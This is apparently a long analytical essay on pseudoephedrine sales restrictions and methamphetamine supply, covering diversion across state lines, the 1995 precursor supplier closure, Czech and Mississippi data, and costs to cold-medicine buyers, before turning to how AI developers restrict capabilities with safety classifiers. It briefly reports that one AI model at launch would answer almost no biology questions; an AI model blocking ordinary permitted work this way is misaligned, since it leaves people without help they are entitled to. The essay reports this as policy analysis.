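A prescription-only rule stopped smurfs from buying within the state, so some of them bought in neighbouring states instead. Oregon's narcotics officers' association asked police to find out where labs had got their pseudoephedrine. In every case that police could trace, it came from a neighbouring state, usually Washington. Officers told federal analysts in 2011 that many smurfing groups had responded to Mississippi's rule by buying from pharmacies in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee.

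Sales records show that people with Oregon identification made over 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states between October 2011 and August 2012. People with Mississippi identification made over 172,000 such purchases after Mississippi's neighbours joined the shared tracking system, which they did at different times between June 2010 and January 2012.

Neither figure measures diversion, because Oregonians with colds could also cross into Washington to buy tablets. GAO accepts that some of the purchases may have been for legitimate use, though officials in one Mississippi sheriff's office believed that a substantial proportion went to labs. The records also do not show how many of the purchases the prescription-only rules caused, because the neighbouring states joined the system at about the time Mississippi's rule began or later, so there is no earlier count for comparison.

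Oregon had very few lab incidents by then, and most of them were dumpsites or old equipment in storage. Labs in Oregon are therefore very unlikely to have used the medicine from most of those 30,000 purchases, although some of it may have gone to labs elsewhere. Mississippi still had hundreds of incidents a year, which makes the sheriff's suspicion more plausible there.

Crossing a border to buy pseudoephedrine takes time and money, and these purchases did not fully replace the lost local supply, since Mississippi's lab count still fell by at least half. Prescriptions were a smaller source. Police in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no lab that had obtained pseudoephedrine through a forged or improper prescription. A drug task force in one Missouri county found prescribed pseudoephedrine in at least three lab incidents, but no sign of forgery or of patients going from doctor to doctor.

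### Smaller batches, imports and a different chemical

The simpler production method that spread from 2007 changed who made the drug. Among labs with recorded capacity that police seized from 2008 to 2011, more than 87% could make less than two ounces at a time, and under 0.5% could make ten pounds or more. The operators usually had low incomes and needed so little pseudoephedrine that a purchase cap high enough for cold patients hindered them less.

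Most of the drug came from much larger operations. GAO cites a DEA estimate that Mexican trafficking organisations, with labs in Mexico and California, produced about 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed. American retail rules could limit this production only where it relied on smurfed tablets. Limiting the rest depended on Mexico's own controls, which tightened quickly. Mexico cut pseudoephedrine imports to the level of legitimate demand from November 2005, required prescriptions from September 2007 and banned nearly all uses in July 2008. The National Drug Intelligence Center, a US federal agency, linked the revival of small American labs partly to these import restrictions. If it was right, the restrictions moved some production back to the United States.

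Large producers then learned to make the drug without pseudoephedrine. Scott Oulton, the DEA's chief of forensics, told the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Hearing on Methamphetamine* (2025) that illegal producers relied on another chemical in the 1980s and moved to pseudoephedrine in the 1990s because it gave a more potent drug. After the federal act of 2005 they returned to the old chemical, and from about 2007 they learned to make the resulting drug full strength through extra processing. Oulton attributes the change to the American restrictions and their enforcement. Mexico's restrictions probably mattered at least as much, since most of the labs that changed were there.

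Almost no small American producers switched to the method that needs no pseudoephedrine. Only 26 of the labs seized in the United States from 2008 to 2011 used it, or 0.05% of those whose type police recorded. The sales limits therefore continued to affect home producers while losing their effect on the producers who supplied most of the market.

### What happened when bulk suppliers closed

Retail rules apply to millions of customers who each buy a few grams, whereas controls on bulk suppliers apply to a small number of companies that handle tonnes. If authorities close one of those companies, producers can suddenly lose much of their supply, while a person with a cold may notice nothing.

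In mid-1995, the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the closure as a natural experiment. They followed the drug's price and purity, and records of hospital admissions, drug treatment, arrests and drug tests in California, from before the closure until well after it. Because the shock affected the whole country, they had no unaffected states to use for comparison, so their case rests on how sharply the measures changed and how many changed together.

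| Measure | Change after the closure |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Down 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

The effects were temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests approached their earlier levels within eighteen months.

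Other data partly support these findings. In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) checked a study that had found similar falls in hospital admissions after federal controls took effect in 1989, 1995 and 1997. For 1995, they found that emergency visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31% nationally, while those involving other drugs rose by 6%. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But federal data showed no price increase in 1995, and a national survey showed no drop in the number of new users.

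The conflict over prices is a problem because a shortage should reduce use mainly by making the drug more expensive. But a national average can easily miss a spike that was over in four months. The survey also counted new users, whereas arrests and emergency visits mostly reflect heavy use. The evidence supports a real shortage that cut heavy use for about a year. Nothing comparable followed the state sales limits of 2004 to 2006.

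Reuter and Caulkins also argue that researchers focus too much on how far an indicator falls and too little on the total harm avoided before it recovers. Suppose hospital admissions halve at once and then climb back in a straight line over eighteen months. The total reduction equals four and a half months of normal admissions, which is considerable but much less than a 50% drop suggests. The burden on companies and patients may not fade at all. If producers adapt while the paperwork stays, a rule whose benefits outweigh its burden in the first year may no longer be justified in the tenth.

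Heavy use fell by about half, but theft and violence barely changed. The price of methamphetamine had tripled, so addicts may have stolen more to pay for less of it, which would cancel part of the benefit. Or the drug may have caused less crime than officials assumed.

### Why some controls worked and others failed

The 1995 closure is a single, dramatic case. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 26 quantitative studies of 37 measures against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. Of these measures, 25 targeted retail sales, 10 targeted wholesale trade, and two were company closures. The reviewers judged 14 measures effective and 23 ineffective.

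Some of the successes were large, including a doubling of price, a 40% fall in purity and a 43% fall in the number of people who had used a drug in the past month. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years. These figures come from individual studies and are not averages. The 40% fall in purity matches a result for heroin after the first federal act took effect in 1989. The reviewers did not calculate an average because the measures, places and outcomes were too different to combine. For the same reason, the count of 14 successes out of 37 does not give the odds that a new rule will work.

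Some of the failed rules restricted chemicals that producers were not using, and others affected small operations that supplied little of the market. The rest failed because suppliers found new sources or routes. American sales limits had the last two problems, since they mostly affected small labs and left producers several ways to adapt.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from one research team, led by James Cunningham, which also found no effect from Oregon's prescription-only rule. Giommoni examined twelve of the team's studies in a separate review and found that ten included a comparison series that the rule should not have affected. But the review also found that similar rules had large effects in some studies and little effect in others, without a clear reason. It criticised the team for making premature assumptions about when a rule would begin to have an effect and for not always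 considering other causes of a sudden change.

The 1989 controls show how much interference from outside events can matter. Emergency visits involving methamphetamine in California fell by 35%, but national visits involving heroin and marijuana, neither of which is made with ephedrine, fell by about a third in the same period. A crackdown on Colombian cocaine traffickers had begun only months earlier. Reuter and Caulkins therefore suspect that whatever reduced visits for other drugs also caused some or even most of the fall in California. Giommoni and colleagues found a high risk of such interference in 7 of the 26 studies they reviewed.

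### A shift to organised groups in the Czech Republic

A restriction can also change who supplies the market. Before 2009, the Czech methamphetamine trade was mostly small kitchen labs using cold medicine from local pharmacies. The government then tightened the rules on these medicines in stages. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) analysed monthly arrests and hospital-treated poisonings from 2004 to 2016.

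Because the rules arrived gradually, the researchers used a structural break test instead of picking a starting date. The test searches a series for points where its average level shifts, and the researchers then checked whether those points fit the timing of the rules. Arrests and poisonings did not drop after 2009, though they should have if the rules had reduced the supply. Methamphetamine arrests shifted upwards in early 2013, and poisonings did so later that year.

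Arrests of foreign nationals rose earlier, with shifts in June 2009 and January 2013. Czech producers had begun to get their medicine from neighbouring countries, and organised groups with industrial-scale labs entered the trade. Petruželka and Barták conclude that the rules plausibly favoured these groups because the groups were better able to get supplies from abroad. They cite a Canadian study that gives a similar explanation for a rise in hospital admissions after some of the country's precursor controls. In Australia, domestic production fell after electronic tracking began, but possession offences did not change.

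The evidence that Czech use did not fall is stronger than the evidence that the rules brought in organised crime. Police made the drug trade a priority in 2013, which could explain the later rise in arrests. The researchers also estimated the 2009 arrest figures statistically because the records were missing, and they date the first shift in arrests of foreigners to that year. They used heroin cases as a check but had no comparison country. Still, Czech producers turned to other countries for cold medicine, and the Czech Republic accounted for 264 of the 300 methamphetamine labs that European Union countries reported in 2017.

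### Did heavy users cut back?

The economist d'Este argues in *Breaking the Crystal Meth Economy* that the American sales limits did reduce drug use. The paper compares crime between 2001 and 2010 across about 2,200 counties, some in states that restricted sales in 2005 and others in states that did not. Burglaries and thefts fell by 5% to 10% in the states with new laws, mostly in the year of the change and the year after. Murders that grew out of brawls and violent arguments fell by 8.2%, while gang killings and murders connected to the drug trade did not change. Crime fell more in rural counties and in places that had had many labs.

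This pattern fits the idea that heavy users who made their own methamphetamine lost their supply, used less of the drug and committed fewer crimes. These users would seldom appear in workplace drug tests, so the result does not directly contradict Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg's finding that use in the adopting states was practically unchanged.

The claim that use fell by 30% to 35% is harder to accept. It relies partly on national figures, such as a 35.7% fall in positive workplace tests between 2004 and 2006. Something other than the state laws may have caused that fall, such as Mexico's cut in pseudoephedrine imports. Dobkin and colleagues compared states with and without laws and found no such difference in workplace tests. d'Este also cites a 30% fall in the share of young adults who had ever used the drug. But people who stop using a drug have still used it, so that share can fall quickly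 only if the people in the survey change.

Treatment records are also inconclusive. Admissions for methamphetamine rose by 34% after the sales limits, and d'Este reads the rise as a sign that users were giving up the drug. In 1995 treatment admissions had fallen by 35%, and Dobkin and Nicosia took that as a sign of reduced use. Both readings may be right, because scarcity can push some users into treatment while leaving fewer people who need it. But since admissions could rise or fall when the drug is scarce, they are weak evidence for either conclusion.

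The fall in crime also seems too large for reduced methamphetamine use alone to explain. According to figures that d'Este quotes, an average of 4.7% of men arrested for property and violent crimes in 2003 tested positive for the drug. If arrests are a fair guide to who commits crime, removing all of these offenders would lower crime by about 5%, and cutting their offending by a third would lower it by less than 2%. The share was far higher in some western cities, at 45% in Sacramento, and a few heavy users may commit many thefts, but an average fall of 5% to 10% still seems too large. A small reduction in heavy use for a year or two is plausible, but the evidence does not establish a larger one.

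### A purer and cheaper drug from Mexico

Twenty years after the sales limits, there is no shortage of methamphetamine. The DEA stated in an earlier national assessment, quoted in NewsNation's *DEA: Cartels now growing coca in Mexico*, that producers in Mexico made nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States. The 2026 National Drug Strategy again names Mexico as a source country for the drug, according to Mexico Daily Post's *Trump’s land-based drug war intensifies at the border with Mexico* (2026). The Mexican news outlet La Silla Rota reports that American intelligence agencies, in a 2026 assessment, describe groups based in Mexico as the main source of illicit drugs entering the United States.

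These producers no longer depend on cold medicine. In the seized samples profiled for DEA's *Annual Methamphetamine Report* on 2024, the main precursor was a chemical other than pseudoephedrine, and purity averaged 95.2%. Oulton puts average purity in the 1990s at 37%. Sellers now barely dilute the drug. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, cites an average purity of 91.3% for street dealers and 95.2% for high-level suppliers.

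Methamphetamine prices have fallen steeply. Jonathan Fairbanks, a DEA agent in Chattanooga, told the U.S. Sentencing Commission that an ounce in Tennessee cost about $1,000 to $1,800 in 2007 and about $250 in 2025, a fall of at least 75% before adjusting for inflation. Recent police data from a wider area are consistent with the 2025 price. According to Caulkins, average prices in those data are about $46 for a single gram, $11 per gram by the ounce and $4 per gram by the pound. At each quantity, methamphetamine costs at most about half as much as cocaine.

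The drug has also spread to places where it used to be rare. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*, a study of three mid-Atlantic cities, cites DEA data showing that methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023. Nationally, overdose deaths involving methamphetamine rose from fewer than 1,000 a year in the early 2000s to an estimated 37,000 in 2023, though many of these deaths also involved the opioid fentanyl.

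A successful restriction on supply should make a drug more expensive, less pure or both. Methamphetamine has become cheaper and purer, so pseudoephedrine controls do not limit the total supply today. They may have limited it for a time, and the market might have grown faster without them. They may also have helped large foreign producers by removing small competitors and giving the remaining producers a reason to perfect another method. The timing fits this idea, but no study discussed here has separated the effect of the controls from other reasons Mexican production grew.

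### When a restriction reduces the total supply

How far a restriction can reduce the supply depends on how much of the drug comes from the source it restricts. Let *s* be that source's share of the total supply, *r* the proportion of the source's output that the restriction stops, and *m* the proportion of this loss that other suppliers replace. The fall in the total supply is then

*s* × *r* × (1 − *m*).

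Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated that the first state laws cut the capacity of American labs by about 25%. If those labs made a fifth of the methamphetamine that Americans used, total supply would have fallen by only 5% even if nobody had replaced the loss. If they made two-fifths, it would have fallen by 10%, which is close to the smallest change that the workplace tests could have detected. Stable drug use alongside a 36% fall in labs therefore does not prove that Mexican producers filled the gap, because the labs may have made too little for their loss to show.

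In 1995, by contrast, the DEA cut off more than half of the precursors at once, and producers needed time to replace them. The replaced share *m* was small at first and approached 1 within eighteen months. A restriction delays large producers longer if they must build new plants or change their chemistry to evade it than if they can recruit more shoppers. The delay can still end, as it did when producers in Mexico learned to make a full-strength drug without pseudoephedrine.

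Coverage also affects *m*. Mississippi's rule was less effective because the same tablets were sold openly in neighbouring states, and it became somewhat more effective when Arkansas and Alabama tightened their own rules. Czech producers could likewise get tablets from across a national border. In both cases, the rule worked better against people who could not easily travel or organise.

When a restriction pushes production elsewhere, it protects the area only from harms that occur at the lab, such as fires and toxic waste. Mississippi therefore gained something when production moved away, but a batch from a distant factory causes as much addiction and overdose as one from a local kitchen. A dangerous answer from an AI model is more like the drug than the lab in this respect, since it is just as dangerous if it comes from another developer's model.

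## What did legitimate buyers of cold medicine lose?

A restriction still burdens patients after producers have found a way around it. In New Zealand, one measure of the average price of methamphetamine rose from about 700 New Zealand dollars in 2008 to just over 800 in 2011, the year pseudoephedrine became a prescription medicine. By October 2014 the price had returned to roughly its 2008 level, according to The New Zealand Initiative's *Pseudoregulation*. The prescription rule remained in force for almost ten more years.

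Hardly anyone has tried to measure what patients lose under such rules. In 2015, nine years after Oregon's rule took effect, Carnevale Associates advised against drafting a national version until someone had studied the effects on patients, prescribing and the health care system.

### What buyers said they would accept

*Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* reports the most direct attempt to put a price on the inconvenience. In November 2014, Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham recruited 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them $1 each to imagine buying cold medicine. After a short introduction to the two main decongestants, each person saw ten sets of four choices: two pseudoephedrine products with different restrictions, an unrestricted phenylephrine product, and buying nothing. Prices varied at random, starting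 from a base of $6 to $30.

The researchers did not ask anyone what a trip to the counter was worth. They inferred it from the choices, using a model in which the chance that someone picks a product is

exp(*V*) for that product ÷ the sum of exp(*V*) for all the products on offer,

where *V* = *a* × price + *b* × restriction, with a separate *b* for each kind of restriction. Comparing *b* with *a* gives the willingness to accept a restriction, which is the price cut that would make up for it. If people are as ready to buy a restricted box at $10 as an unrestricted one at $18, the restriction costs them $8.

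| Feature | All respondents (1,561) | Bought pseudoephedrine in the past year (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription required | $14.17 | $15.38 |
| Sold from behind the counter | $9.68 | $12.43 |
| Phenylephrine instead of pseudoephedrine | $4.09 | $7.35 |
| Identification required | −$0.65 (not significant) | −$2.54 |
| Purchase limit | −$3.85 | −$5.08 |

A negative figure means that respondents would supposedly pay extra for the restriction. The error ranges are fairly wide, from $9.76 to $18.58 for the prescription requirement and from $7.03 to $12.33 for the behind-the-counter requirement. The $14.17 prescription figure covers only the inconvenience, not the doctor's charge, because the researchers asked people what they usually paid for a visit and added that to the product's price.

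These amounts look too high. In Mississippi's sales data, the average pack of pseudoephedrine cost about $10 in 2009, so the average respondent would have wanted nearly the whole price back for having to ask a pharmacist for it. The researchers warn that people choosing between imaginary products may give less attention to price than real shoppers do, which would inflate the estimates. The result for purchase limits is also odd, because a cold sufferer gains nothing from a limit of one box a month, although some respondents may have approved of it as a policy.

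The signs of some published coefficients also contradict the paper's conclusions. In the model, a positive coefficient means people are more likely to choose a product. The price coefficient is negative (−0.10), as expected, but the coefficients for counter sale (0.98) and prescriptions (1.44) are positive. Taken literally, the published signs would mean that respondents preferred the restricted products and disliked purchase limits. This may only be a presentation error. The paper's interpretation fits the phenylephrine results better, since recent buyers of pseudoephedrine ought to be the least willing to give it up. The survey data are public, so someone could check, but until then the dollar figures are a rough indication at best.

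The sample's limits matter most for the result on identification. Every respondent had a computer and was comfortable typing a Social Security number into a website, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who have no driving licence or dislike handing one over. Only about one in nine respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 43% of American adults. Giving this group extra weight corrects the proportions but cannot make its members typical of the people they represent. The researchers also left out every choice to buy nothing, which is what a shopper chooses when a rule is too much trouble.

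Finlay and colleagues used the weight of pseudoephedrine sold in 2010 to estimate national costs. Americans had bought the equivalent of 70.7 million large boxes. The researchers subtracted 19.5% for diversion, following a DEA estimate, and multiplied the remaining 57 million by their cost per box. They estimated that behind-the-counter sales cost about $550 million a year and that a prescription requirement would cost about $810 million. Manufacturers' total sales of these products were only about $600 million a year, according to Suydam (2010), who testified to the Senate for their trade group, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA).

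This multiplication applies the full cost of the rule to every box. But people who stop buying lose less than that, or they would have put up with the rule and kept buying. Counting them at the full cost pushes both totals up, while leaving out doctors' charges pushes the prescription total down. In a country that already keeps the medicine behind the counter, as the United States has since 2006, the estimated added cost of a prescription rule is the difference between the two totals, or about $260 million.

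### Who gets refused at the counter

People with colds may fear being refused as well as having to ask. The best record of refusals comes from Western Australia, where pharmacists use ProjectSTOP, an online system that shows them a customer's recent purchases. Pharmacies could join from 2007 and had to use it from November 2010. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* covers 2,573,905 requests at 572 pharmacies between December 2007 and February 2014.

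Pharmacists allowed 95.7% of the requests and refused 0.9%, or about 23,000. They recorded another 2.2% as "safety sales", which staff could make if they feared for their own safety. For the rest, they sold the medicine without recording the customer's details.

Seasonal patterns suggest that pharmacists rarely refused outright to sell to someone with a cold. People catch more colds in winter, while producers presumably want tablets all year round. After adjusting for other trends, there were about two and a half times as many requests in winter as in summer, but only about 8% more refusals. If suspicious requests arrive evenly through the year and pharmacists wrongly refuse a fixed share of ordinary customers, the 8% difference implies that ordinary customers made up roughly a tenth of those refused, or some 2,000 people in six years. This estimate is crude, because the seasonal figures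 for refusals have wide margins of error and pharmacists may check less carefully when they are busy in winter.

Refusal counts leave out people who were put off asking at all. Requests did not drop suddenly in November 2010, when the system became compulsory, as we would expect if it had put many people off at once. They did fall by about 7% a year from then on, whereas any earlier decline was too small to distinguish from no change. The average pharmacy received 3.8 requests a month per 100,000 residents before the change and 3.1 after it.

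The researchers suggest that the system deterred people who were buying for illegal labs. That is plausible, because refusals had been rising by 14% a year and then began to fall by 20% a year. But requests fell by nearly a fifth, which is far more than the share that pharmacists ever refused. Some of the missing requests may have come from people buying for labs who used to pass the check. Others may have come from patients who had switched to phenylephrine, as the researchers acknowledge. Part of the drop may not be real, since the number of pharmacies in the system more than doubled and those that joined late may have been smaller.

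Australia had also made the medicine available only from a pharmacist in 2006, and Western Australia had required identification since July 2007. The study therefore shows the effect of adding one more step to rules that customers already knew, but not how much the earlier steps had burdened them.

### Mississippi's missing boxes

Requiring a prescription has a much more visible effect on sales. GAO obtained sales figures for Mississippi from before and after the state's requirement took effect in July 2010.

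| Units in Mississippi | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine sold without a prescription | 731,522 | 383,313 | 3,328 |
| Prescriptions filled for pseudoephedrine | 17,221 | 96,454 | 187,680 |
| Total pseudoephedrine | 748,743 | 479,767 | 191,008 |
| Phenylephrine sold | 1,137,699 | 1,155,900 | 1,087,800 |

Pseudoephedrine sales fell by almost 558,000 units, or about three-quarters, in two years. The real drop in units was probably steeper. The earlier totals leave out Walmart's nonprescription sales because Walmart does not share sales data for individual products, while the prescription figures cover every licensed pharmacy in the state. But a prescription may contain more tablets than an ordinary box, so the amount of medicine may have fallen less sharply than the number of units.

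Some of the lost sales had never been to patients. If the DEA's national estimate of 19.5% held in Mississippi, about 146,000 of the boxes sold in 2009 went to illegal uses, and the other 412,000 lost sales were to ordinary buyers. The diverted share may well have been higher in a state with so many labs, and the number of labs fell by at least half after the rule. But diversion could explain the whole drop only if producers had been getting three out of every four boxes. GAO notes that estimates of diversion vary greatly.

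Some of the Mississippians who bought pseudoephedrine in neighbouring states were surely patients. They still got their medicine, but they had to spend time and petrol travelling to buy it.

Phenylephrine was the obvious replacement for the rest of the former buyers, yet its sales were 4% lower in 2011 than in 2009. GAO suggests that buyers may have thought it didn't work, used other remedies, or left their colds untreated. Manufacturers had also recalled several phenylephrine products because of production problems, which could have hidden a switch to phenylephrine. Sales fell by 68,100 units from 2010 to 2011. If, for example, the recalls alone would have reduced sales by 150,000 units, then about 82,000 units went to new customers.

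The prescription rule probably also caused little switching because buyers content with phenylephrine had already had plenty of time to change. When the rule began, pseudoephedrine had been behind the counter for four years, and phenylephrine, which was on the open shelf, already outsold it. The people still asking for pseudoephedrine in 2009 were patients who wanted that particular drug and people buying it for labs.

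Sales totals cannot distinguish between these explanations. Pseudoephedrine sales fall by one box and phenylephrine sales stay the same whether someone leaves a cold untreated, someone treats it with a nasal spray, or a box no longer reaches a lab. GAO's comparison included neither phenylephrine sales from a neighbouring state with the same recalls but no prescription rule nor a survey asking Mississippians what they took for their last cold, either of which would have helped.

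### Why few people complained

Officials in both states heard very little from patients. Oregon's pharmacy board received a few complaints at first and none after some months, and Mississippi's received none. The National Consumers League and the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA) told GAO that they had heard nothing from patients in either state. Both groups followed the issue of patients' access to pseudoephedrine and had surveyed the public about it in earlier years.

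A lack of complaints to the state pharmacy board doesn't show that the burden was small. A person with a blocked nose who can't get the usual tablets will be better within days and is unlikely to look up the board's address. Each loss is minor, so nobody suffers enough to organise a protest, even if hundreds of thousands of people are affected. People who cross a state line for their medicine have a reason to keep quiet about it. Complaining also seems pointless to anyone who doesn't think the board could change a law the legislature has passed.

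In a survey that Harris Interactive ran for AAFA (2010), 64% of patients preferred electronic tracking to a prescription requirement. Their strongest objections were about cost, convenience, and doubts that the law would work. In AAFA (2013), 62% opposed a prescription rule. Only one patient in five could see a doctor on the same day, 22% had to wait more than a week, and 42% of visits required time off. A week's wait is long for someone who wants a decongestant for a cold. It matters less to someone with hay fever; households in the survey dealt with allergy symptoms for almost 70 days a year.

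Surveys have the opposite weakness to complaints. Answering one takes little effort, and most respondents had never lived under a prescription rule, so they were predicting how much one would bother them. In a South Carolina poll that CHPA publicised, 57% said that getting a prescription would be somewhat or very inconvenient, but a large minority did not. In Mississippi, however, complaints did surface once repeal was under discussion.

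### Doctors' time and patients without insurance

As far as anyone could tell, prescription rules did not cause the surge in doctors' appointments that manufacturers had warned of. Doctors' associations in Oregon told GAO that members had noticed no real effect on their practices and thought that having fewer labs was worth the inconvenience. Mississippi's association asked a limited sample of members in family practice, emergency care and addiction treatment, who had seen no increase in appointments. Many patients phoned or faxed for a prescription. The state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, already paid for pseudoephedrine only with a prescription, so they did not have to change their policy.

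The light workload is good for doctors, but it is weaker evidence of how patients fared. If three-quarters of purchases disappear because buyers give up, few people will visit a doctor for the medicine, even though many are going without.

The burden is also uneven. A patient with a regular doctor and good insurance may need only a phone call. Someone without a doctor may first have to see one in person as a new patient, and someone without insurance pays for the visit. GAO expected uninsured people to face higher costs but had no figures for how much they paid or how many stopped treating their colds. Avalere's *Prescription-Only Pseudoephedrine-Containing Products Contribute to Growing Primary Care Physician Shortage* adds that 57 million Americans live in places with too few doctors, where even an insured patient may struggle to get an appointment.

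### What the manufacturers' studies counted

The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, whose members stood to lose sales, paid for most of the attempts to estimate in advance what prescription rules would cost. Avalere's *Managing Access to Pseudoephedrine* favours electronic tracking on the ground that it would reduce illegal purchases without burdening legitimate users, but the number of meth labs stayed high in the states that had used tracking longest.

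In 2011, the health consultancy Avalere estimated 579,315 additional doctor visits nationwide in the first year, costing insurers and public programmes $32.4 million. Later work started from these estimates. Drug Store News' *Study* (2013) describes how the economist Alex Brill used them in a report funded by CHPA. Brill put the cost of the extra visits at $59 million once consumers' share was included. Other researchers made estimates for single states. CHPA funded one for Oklahoma, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, and acknowledged a grant for another on Tennessee. It also publicised a study of West Virginia.

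| Area | Extra doctor visits a year | Estimated cost of the visits |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Avalere) | 579,315 | $32.4 million to insurers and public programmes |
| United States (Brill) | Based on Avalere | $59 million |
| Tennessee | More than 497,000 | $44.3 million |
| Oklahoma | Almost 300,000 | Up to $60 million |
| West Virginia | 78,817 | $1.8 million for the uninsured alone |

These numbers cannot all be right. The three states together would have about 876,000 extra visits, 50% more than Avalere expected in the entire country. Drug Store News' *Oklahoma impact study* gives a cost for Oklahoma that matches Brill's for all fifty states. According to The Missouri Times' *New study says Rx-only laws fail to address meth supply and demand*, a later report by Brill raised the national figure to $130 million in the first year, including $40 million that would fall directly on consumers.

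The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knew how many buyers would go to a doctor and how many would give up. *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach*, in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, summarises a CHPA-backed forecast that pseudoephedrine use would fall by 83% and that about 60 million people would not seek treatment for colds or allergies. Mississippi's sales did fall by nearly that much. But the forecast counts everyone who stops buying pseudoephedrine as untreated, although some would use a spray or another tablet. The Tennessee study assumes nearly the opposite, that a great many people would go to the doctor. Mississippi's pharmacies filled 187,680 pseudoephedrine prescriptions in 2011, many of them without a doctor's visit. Tennessee has a little over twice as many people, so at the same rate it would have had around 400,000 visits even if every prescription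 had required one.

Brill's report also counts $219 million in sales tax that states would lose over ten years because they do not tax prescription medicines. Buyers would keep that money, so it is not a loss to society. The report's headline figure of "more than $278 million" adds this ten-year sum to $59 million for doctor visits in the first year alone. Brill cites the $25 billion in productivity lost to the common cold each year, but that is the cost under the existing rules, and the report does not estimate how much a prescription rule would add.

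Industry funding doesn't change the fact that patients would lose time and some would lose treatment, and no public agency had produced a competing estimate. Finlay and colleagues ran an independent experiment funded by the National Science Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. They estimated a far larger total than Brill's $59 million because they put a dollar value on the inconvenience of buying every box, while Brill counted only extra visits to the doctor. A legislator could not rely on either number.

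### The decongestant that did not work

These estimates cover people who wanted pseudoephedrine and met an obstacle. Many more shoppers avoided the obstacle by taking a phenylephrine product from the open shelf. Manufacturers had reformulated many of their medicines with phenylephrine, which can't be turned into methamphetamine, so that customers could still buy an oral decongestant without restrictions.

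Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slides on phenylephrine's history show that the agency proposed treating the drug as safe and effective in 1985 and confirmed this in 1994. Doubts grew as phenylephrine replaced pseudoephedrine. The body absorbs only about 38% of an oral dose of phenylephrine in usable form, compared with all of a dose of pseudoephedrine. There was also little evidence that phenylephrine tablets worked better than a placebo.

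Three academics at the University of Florida petitioned the FDA, arguing that the evidence did not show that the approved 10-milligram dose worked. In December 2007, an advisory committee reviewed two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials, one from the petitioners and one from CHPA. The committee supported the existing dose but said that studies of higher doses would be useful. Five years later, GAO found that researchers had done little of that work.

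CHPA told the committee at the time that phenylephrine was effective. But when arguing against prescription rules, it stressed that phenylephrine was a poor replacement for pseudoephedrine, because it wears off within about four hours and many consumers find that it works less well. These positions are in tension, though both could be true of a weak but real decongestant.

In September 2023 the FDA gave the committee newer data, and this time the committee concluded that the evidence did not show that oral phenylephrine relieves congestion at the recommended dose. Neither the committee nor the agency raised concerns about the drug's safety, as the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA Clarifies Results of Recent Advisory Committee Meeting on Oral Phenylephrine* notes. In November 2024 the FDA proposed to remove the ingredient from the list of decongestants that companies may sell without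 individual approval. It cited lack of effectiveness, according to CHPA's *Comments Regarding Amending OTC Monograph M012* (2025).

CHPA objected that no data since 2007 justified the change. It also pointed out, as RAPS's *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from use* reports, that phenylephrine is the only oral decongestant people can buy without purchase restrictions. The second point is true and makes the finding regrettable, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding.

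The popular cold medicine DayQuil still contained phenylephrine in July 2026, nearly three years after the committee's vote, and the removal was still only a proposal (Richman, 2026, *Should DayQuil be legal?*). A final order would take effect a year after publication, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph*, so companies can keep selling the tablets until at least the middle of 2027.

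Shoppers who chose the easier product didn't have to queue, sign for it or see a doctor, but if it worked no better than a placebo, they lost the whole benefit of a decongestant as well as the money they spent. Because colds clear up by themselves, these buyers had little chance of noticing that the tablets did nothing, and so little reason to complain. In sales figures, their purchases look the same as those of satisfied customers.

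The number of people in this position could be very large. Mississippians bought 1.14 million units of phenylephrine products in 2009, before anyone there needed a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Not all of those buyers lost something to the restrictions, since some would have picked phenylephrine anyway and many of the products also contain a painkiller that does work. Manufacturers and the FDA share responsibility, because manufacturers chose the replacement and the FDA vouched for it. But the counter rules of 2004 to 2006 gave manufacturers their reason to reformulate, and probably moved more patients to an ineffective medicine than the prescription rules did.

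In the choice experiment, the average respondent would have accepted phenylephrine for a discount of $4.09 but wanted $9.68 to ask at the counter, so at equal prices a typical shopper would take the box from the shelf. The $4.09 figure reflects what people believed about phenylephrine in 2014, and they would presumably have wanted a larger discount if they had known it did not work. In Mississippi, whether former pseudoephedrine buyers switched to phenylephrine or took nothing matters less than it seemed to, because neither would have relieved their congestion.

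If the FDA finalizes *Proposed Administrative Order OTC000036*, anyone who wants a decongestant tablet will have to ask for it at the counter. Nasal sprays will stay on the open shelf, including phenylephrine sprays, which the order does not cover.

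## How do AI developers restrict capabilities, and what burden do they report?

AI developers have to train a safety classifier to recognise dangerous requests from their wording. Anthropic has explained how it does this for its Claude Fable models and published several figures on how often the safeguards interrupt users. The first of these models, Fable 5, came out on June 9, 2026, and at launch would answer almost no biology questions.

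### From written rules to a blocked request

Developers first write rules for what the classifier should stop. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, mainly by whether they would help attackers more than defenders.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
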